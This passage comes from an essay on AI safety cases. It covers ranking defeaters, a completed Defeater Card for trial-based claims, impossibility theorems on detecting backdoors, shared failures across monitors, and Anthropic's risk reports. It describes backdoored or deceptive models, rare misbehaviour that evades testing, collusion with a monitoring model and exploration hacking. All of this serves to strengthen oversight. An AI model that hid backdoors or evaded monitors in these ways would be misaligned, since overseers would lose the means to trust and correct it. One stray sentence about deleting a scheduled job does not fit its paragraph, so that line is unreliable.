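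Barrett and colleagues try this on two defeaters from a safety case about cyberattacks. The first is that new kinds of attack have gone unnoticed for weeks. They give it a probability of 0.75, an impact of 0.08 and an effort of 0.6, so it scores 1.38. The second is that managers under pressure to keep a system online have ignored shutdown procedures. Its values are 0.65, 0.03 and 0.8 in the same order, so it scores 0.85. The team should therefore investigate slow detection first.

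Adding probability to impact is questionable. Suppose two defeaters each have an effort of 1. One is 90% likely to be correct but would not change confidence in the top claim, so it scores 0.9. The other is 30% likely to be correct and would shift confidence by 0.5, so it scores 0.8. Multiplying probability by impact would give 0 and 0.15, which more sensibly ranks the second defeater first. Barrett and colleagues do note that their impact figures are about a tenth the size of their probabilities, and they advise teams to check how much the ranking depends on the weights.

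Most theorems in a safety case undercut an inference, so this method puts them first. They also take fairly little work to investigate, because the theorem is already proved and the team only has to work out whether its own argument relies on what the theorem rules out. The company should delete the scheduled job immediately, even though the method, taken literally, would put studying debate theory first.

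The size of the repair matters more to the battery company than the score does. Suppose the company spends two months on another 20,000 trial tasks, then decides it needs a gateway between the assistant and the network to address the doubt about backdoors. The gateway will refuse some commands that always worked in the trials, and the assistant may look for ways around the refusals. The new trials will have tested a system that the company no longer plans to use. This is why Barrett and colleagues want teams to find the largest changes early. They also warn that their score treats defeaters as independent, although one repair can make another defeater irrelevant.

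### A completed card

Gohar and colleagues designed the Defeater Card so that a reviewer can follow a defeater years after the people who raised it have left. Each card starts with an identifier, a tag, a type, a version, a date and a status. The remaining fields come under six questions:

- What: the claim or evidence affected, a description of the defeater, and how someone discovered it.
- Why: the rationale, the assumptions and the severity.
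- Who: the reviewers' expertise and any automated tools they used.
- When: what sets the problem off, how often, and at what stage of the system's life.
- Where: the component and the operating conditions.
- How: the mitigation, the evidence that it works, its limits and the risk that remains.

Gohar and colleagues complain that some published defeaters amount to "Unless it doesn't work." A defeater based on a theorem can be just as empty, such as "unless verification is impossible". The card below is for the inference from the company's trial tasks. The standard template has no separate lines for a theorem, a verdict or the events that would reopen the question, so this card adds them.

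| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier and status | TEST-2, version 1, December 2026; open until the repair is in place |
| Claim affected | The assistant will do nothing seriously harmful in use |
| Defeater | It did no harm in 20,000 trial tasks, so it will do no serious harm in use, *unless* the inputs that set off harm are rare in the trials and common in real work |
| Kind | Undercutting: the trial results may be accurate, but the claim doesn't follow from them |
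| Theorem | Srivastava's lower limit on the error of testing with random inputs |
| Assumptions | The tester sees only outputs; a harmful model could match a harmless one on everything except the triggers |
| Source | Published mathematics; no incident so far |
| Severity | High. If one trial task in a million and one real request in ten were triggers, 20,000 trials would have a 2% chance of including one |
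| Reviewers | A statistician, who checked the proof, and a battery engineer, who compared the trial tasks with real requests; no automated tools |
| When and where | From the first day of use, whenever the assistant runs code or advises on an experiment |
| Verdict | Defeats the inference as written |
| Repair | Claim only that harm occurs in fewer than 1 in 6,700 tasks like the trials, with 95% confidence. Begin with 30 scientists and reversible tasks, and have a monitor check each action before it takes effect |
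| Evidence for the repair | Thirty scientists make about 600 requests a day, which gives a 95% chance of meeting any trigger that occurs in 1 request in 200 |
| Limits and remaining risk | Rarer triggers could go unseen, the monitor may not recognise harm, and bad advice could cause damage months later |
| Reopen if | The company retrains or replaces the model, connects it to new equipment or gives it to another department; the monitor records a harmful action; or real requests drift away from the trial tasks |

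A team can make a safety case look well tested by filling out cards for minor problems and leaving out serious ones, which Gohar and colleagues call "defeater hacking". With theorems, the easiest way to do this is to file ten cards about irrelevant results, each with the verdict "does not reach". Reviewers should therefore check that each inference in the argument has been seriously challenged, instead of counting cards.

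### Four repairs and their prices

The company can often repair a claim by narrowing it. Ordinary training records would support a truthfulness claim limited to questions whose answers an engineer can check without help. But the company trained the assistant by debate because it wanted answers that people can't check. The narrower claim doesn't cover those answers, so the scientists have to test the cell themselves.

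It makes more sense to keep the hacking claim and replace the evidence for it. Instead of relying on failed exercises, the company can hire security experts to train a copy of the model on good demonstrations and then test it again. This takes expert time, and if the copy learns to hack, the company must also guard or delete a dangerous model and work out whether the original already had the skill.

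The backdoor claim is a good candidate for repair through a change in the system's design. With the gateway in place, the company can show that restricted data stays inside whether or not the model has a backdoor. Safety engineers generally prefer this kind of repair. Feakins and two fellow assurance researchers say the usual order is to eliminate a hazard if possible and only then to reduce its likelihood or severity. However, the gateway blocks some harmless requests, and the company has to repeat its trials with the gateway installed.

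The gateway can't stop a backdoored assistant from giving false advice about an overheating cell. If the company has no better evidence about this risk, it can accept the doubt and limit deployment. It doesn't know how likely the bad outcome is, but it can assume the worst will happen and limit the damage. For example, it could let the assistant advise only on small cells, tested in an empty fireproof room where the worst fire would cost $200,000. Even if the backdoor exists and somebody uses it, the loss would be far below the $10 million in the top claim and nobody would be hurt. The company then couldn't use the assistant for large battery packs, where good advice would be worth the most.

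Somebody also has to take responsibility for the remaining risk. Feakins and colleagues describe a practice in which a named "risk owner" decides whether to accept it or spend more on reducing it. Under the British regulatory standard "as low as reasonably practicable", the owner may stop when further work would cost grossly more than the improvement is worth. An impossibility theorem can help with that judgement. If no practical amount of black-box testing can find a certain kind of backdoor, spending more on such tests won't protect against it, and the money should go to the gateway or the fireproof room instead.

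### When a second argument adds nothing

The company might try to keep the defeated argument and add another beside it, as in defence in depth, where several protections cover for each other's failures. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) calculate that ten protections that each fail 10% of the time will all fail together once in ten billion times if their failures are independent. If they always fail in the same conditions, all ten fail together 10% of the time, so having ten is no safer than having one.

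A theorem can imply that layers share a failure that adding more layers won't remove. Suppose each round of testing independently misses 10% of ordinary backdoors, and 1% of all backdoors use a digital signature as the trigger, which no practical test will hit. One round misses 10.9% of all backdoors, two miss about 2%, three miss 1.1%, and a hundred still miss 1%. If the supplier is a skilled adversary, the share with signature triggers could be far higher.

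The company can check whether two arguments share this weakness by comparing the evidence each one relies on. A second testing firm would see only the model's outputs, as the company did in its own trials, so the signature theorem defeats both arguments. The scan reads the weights, so that theorem doesn't apply to it, though other theorems leave some doubt about it. The gateway doesn't rely on detecting a backdoor, so it is the most useful of the three as a second argument, at least for protecting data.

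Dung and Mai examined seven alignment techniques in this way, checking each for seven conditions under which it might fail. The three easiest to add to current training share almost all their failure modes. They are training on human ratings, training on ratings from another AI, and weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model. All three could fail if, for example, a model learned early to fake good behaviour, or if judging an answer turned out to be about as hard as producing it. A safety case that cited all three would have much less support than it seemed to.

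Dung and Mai suggest combining debate with representation engineering, which finds and changes the internal patterns that correspond to concepts such as honesty. Unlike debate, representation engineering isn't vulnerable to collusion between models. A model that learned early to deceive might evade representation engineering, but they think debate could expose it. Both methods could still fail if the model generalised badly from its training.

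Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it rests on their judgement, not on measurements. The advantage they see in debate also looks doubtful. They base it on theorems showing that honest strategies succeed, but exploration hacking could keep training from finding those strategies. Deception early in training could then defeat both techniques.

The same mistake occurs in ordinary engineering. One of the cards that Gohar and colleagues filled in concerns a drone that combines radar, cameras and position broadcasts from other aircraft to avoid collisions. The safety case assumed that the sensors would compensate for one another's errors. When the sensors were badly calibrated, combining them amplified the errors they had in common, and the drone took evasive action late in two of eight test flights.

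AISI lists the independence of evidence as an open research problem, partly because an AI could supply many pieces of evidence that look separate but come from one source.

### What Anthropic's risk reports say

Developers have begun to publish long arguments about the risks of their own models. Anthropic called its October 2025 pilot a risk report rather than a safety case, explaining that it described the existing level of risk and did not argue that the risk had met a level set in advance. This makes the document harder to defeat with a theorem, because an estimate of risk can allow for a danger that is impossible to rule out, while a claim to have ruled it out would fail.

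Anthropic's February 2026 *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 concludes that the risk of the model contributing to a catastrophe through its own harmful actions is "very low but not negligible". Anthropic says it knows of no way to fully rule out new kinds of misbehaviour in situations it hasn't tested. It expects backdoors planted by poisoning the training data to be especially hard to catch. In its argument, Anthropic then assumes that the model may have rare bad behaviours that nobody has found, and relies partly on monitoring and security to contain them.

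This is close to what the theorems about testing and backdoors imply a developer should do, but the main sections of the report cite no impossibility theorem. Anthropic relies instead on experience with its own methods. In one exercise, for example, researchers gave a model an odd behaviour, and Anthropic's automated auditor found it in seven cases out of ten. Anthropic also tried to measure whether Opus 4.6 could misbehave so rarely that the misbehaviour wouldn't show up in tests but would in a large deployment. It concluded that it hadn't drawn out the model's full ability at this task and put no confidence in the results.

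The signature theorem would have made one of these admissions more precise. "We know of no way" leaves open the possibility that a larger set of tests would be enough. The theorem shows that, if one-way functions exist, there are possible models for which no practical set of tests would be enough. Anthropic's conclusion wouldn't have changed, because the company never claimed that its tests had ruled out every trigger.

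The report is more exposed to shared failures. Anthropic says that none of its monitoring and security measures gives very strong assurance alone, but that together they make it reasonably confident. Several of these measures depend on one earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, which monitored a sample of the new model's coding work, reviewed proposed code changes, and scored some of the safety tests. A blind spot in Opus 4.5 could weaken all of these at once. Anthropic considers collusion between the models unlikely. Its researchers also spent tens of hours reading transcripts to check the scoring in the most important settings, but they read only a handful from one of the sabotage tests.

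For anyone filling in a card, the most useful part of the report is its table of events that would call its claims into doubt. These include a study showing that a model of similar ability can get past the full set of audits, a score above 60% on a test of completing a hidden task without a monitor noticing (Opus 4.6 scored 18%), and a deployment in which fewer than 25 technical staff can see what the model is doing. The same table could include mathematical results. For example, the battery company might reopen its backdoor claim if somebody proved that undetectable backdoors can exist in networks whose layers were all trained in the ordinary way.

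Anthropic has had to revise its assessments quickly. According to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, Anthropic admitted in an April 2026 risk update that its training, monitoring and evaluation would not be rigorous enough for more capable models. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that by August Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk of misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

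Outside reviewers have also found undercutting defeaters without using a theorem. METR is an organisation that evaluates AI models. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concludes that the section does not adequately support Anthropic's claim that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research is very low.

### The assurance researchers' critique

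Feakins and colleagues think that much of the work on safety cases for frontier AI uses the term without following the method from safety engineering. In industries such as aviation, engineers start a safety case when they start designing the system and maintain it until the system is retired. AI researchers have mostly written theirs about the decision to deploy a finished model. They therefore argue that the model is safe because the developer looked for problems and found none. Feakins and colleagues say that nobody would accept an aircraft merely because it hadn't crashed in tests, without evidence about how engineers designed and built it.

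The theorems about testing and backdoors support the same complaint mathematically, because they most directly undercut the inference from finding no problem to there being none. They apply much less to evidence from development, such as records of who controlled the random numbers in training. Anthropic's report does include some evidence of this kind. The first of its four main claims is that Anthropic's training gives models little incentive to acquire dangerous goals. Part of the evidence for this claim is that a model reviewed every training environment for incentives to seek power.

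A company that buys its model, as the battery company did, may be unable to follow this advice. Evidence from development also doesn't rescue every defeated argument. Feakins and colleagues doubt that formal methods, which prove properties of software mathematically, will work on large general-purpose networks, because engineers have long struggled to apply them to much simpler programs. The battery company's gateway avoids this difficulty because the proof covers a small program, not the network.

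Feakins and colleagues also warn about "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise for approving a decision already made. Defeater Cards could end up the same way, and they are useful only if an open card can delay a launch.

### Is a negative result worth having?

In its call for research proposals, AISI asks for impossibility results as well as guarantees. Several of its questions would be worth answering whether the result is positive or negative. For example, the only known way to construct the estimator in prover-estimator debate takes exponential time. AISI suspects that this is unavoidable and asks researchers to prove it or find a counterexample. A proof would give them reason to stop looking for a faster general method and look instead for extra assumptions that make the problem easier.

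This fits how the institute plans its research. Pfau (2025) explains in *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* that the institute's alignment team sketches a safety case, breaks it into subclaims, and then funds many parallel attempts to support each one. A proof that a model only ever produces safe outputs would be ideal but "seems hard", so the team is looking for a combination of theory showing that a fully trained model is safe and experiments showing that training was complete. Under this plan, a theorem that defeats one subclaim can save the cost of every project working on it.

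Suppose the battery company is considering a 40-week project to build a better backdoor test, and thinks there is a 30% chance that a known theorem defeats the argument the test would support. Spending a week finding out first would save an average of 12 weeks of wasted work.

The calculation assumes that the company has a better use for those weeks. If it knew of no other way to deal with backdoors and intended to launch anyway, the theorem would change at most the wording of the safety case. A result can also be useless because nobody was relying on what it rules out. For example, another proof that no program can verify every AI system would not affect the company's certificate or Anthropic's report. AISI seems aware of this problem, because it asks for cases in which a type of oversight provably can't guarantee safety but adds that they should correspond to problems people want to solve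 in deployment.

Even so, a defeater can be useful long before anyone has a repair. Barnes and Christiano described obfuscated arguments in 2020 without offering a remedy, and the problem still shaped the protocol and the safety case sketch that appeared five years later. A company can't wait five years for a repair, but it can almost always limit deployment, which requires no new mathematics. If a theorem defeats an important step and no other argument replaces it, a company that still launches on the same scale as before never based its decision on the safety case.
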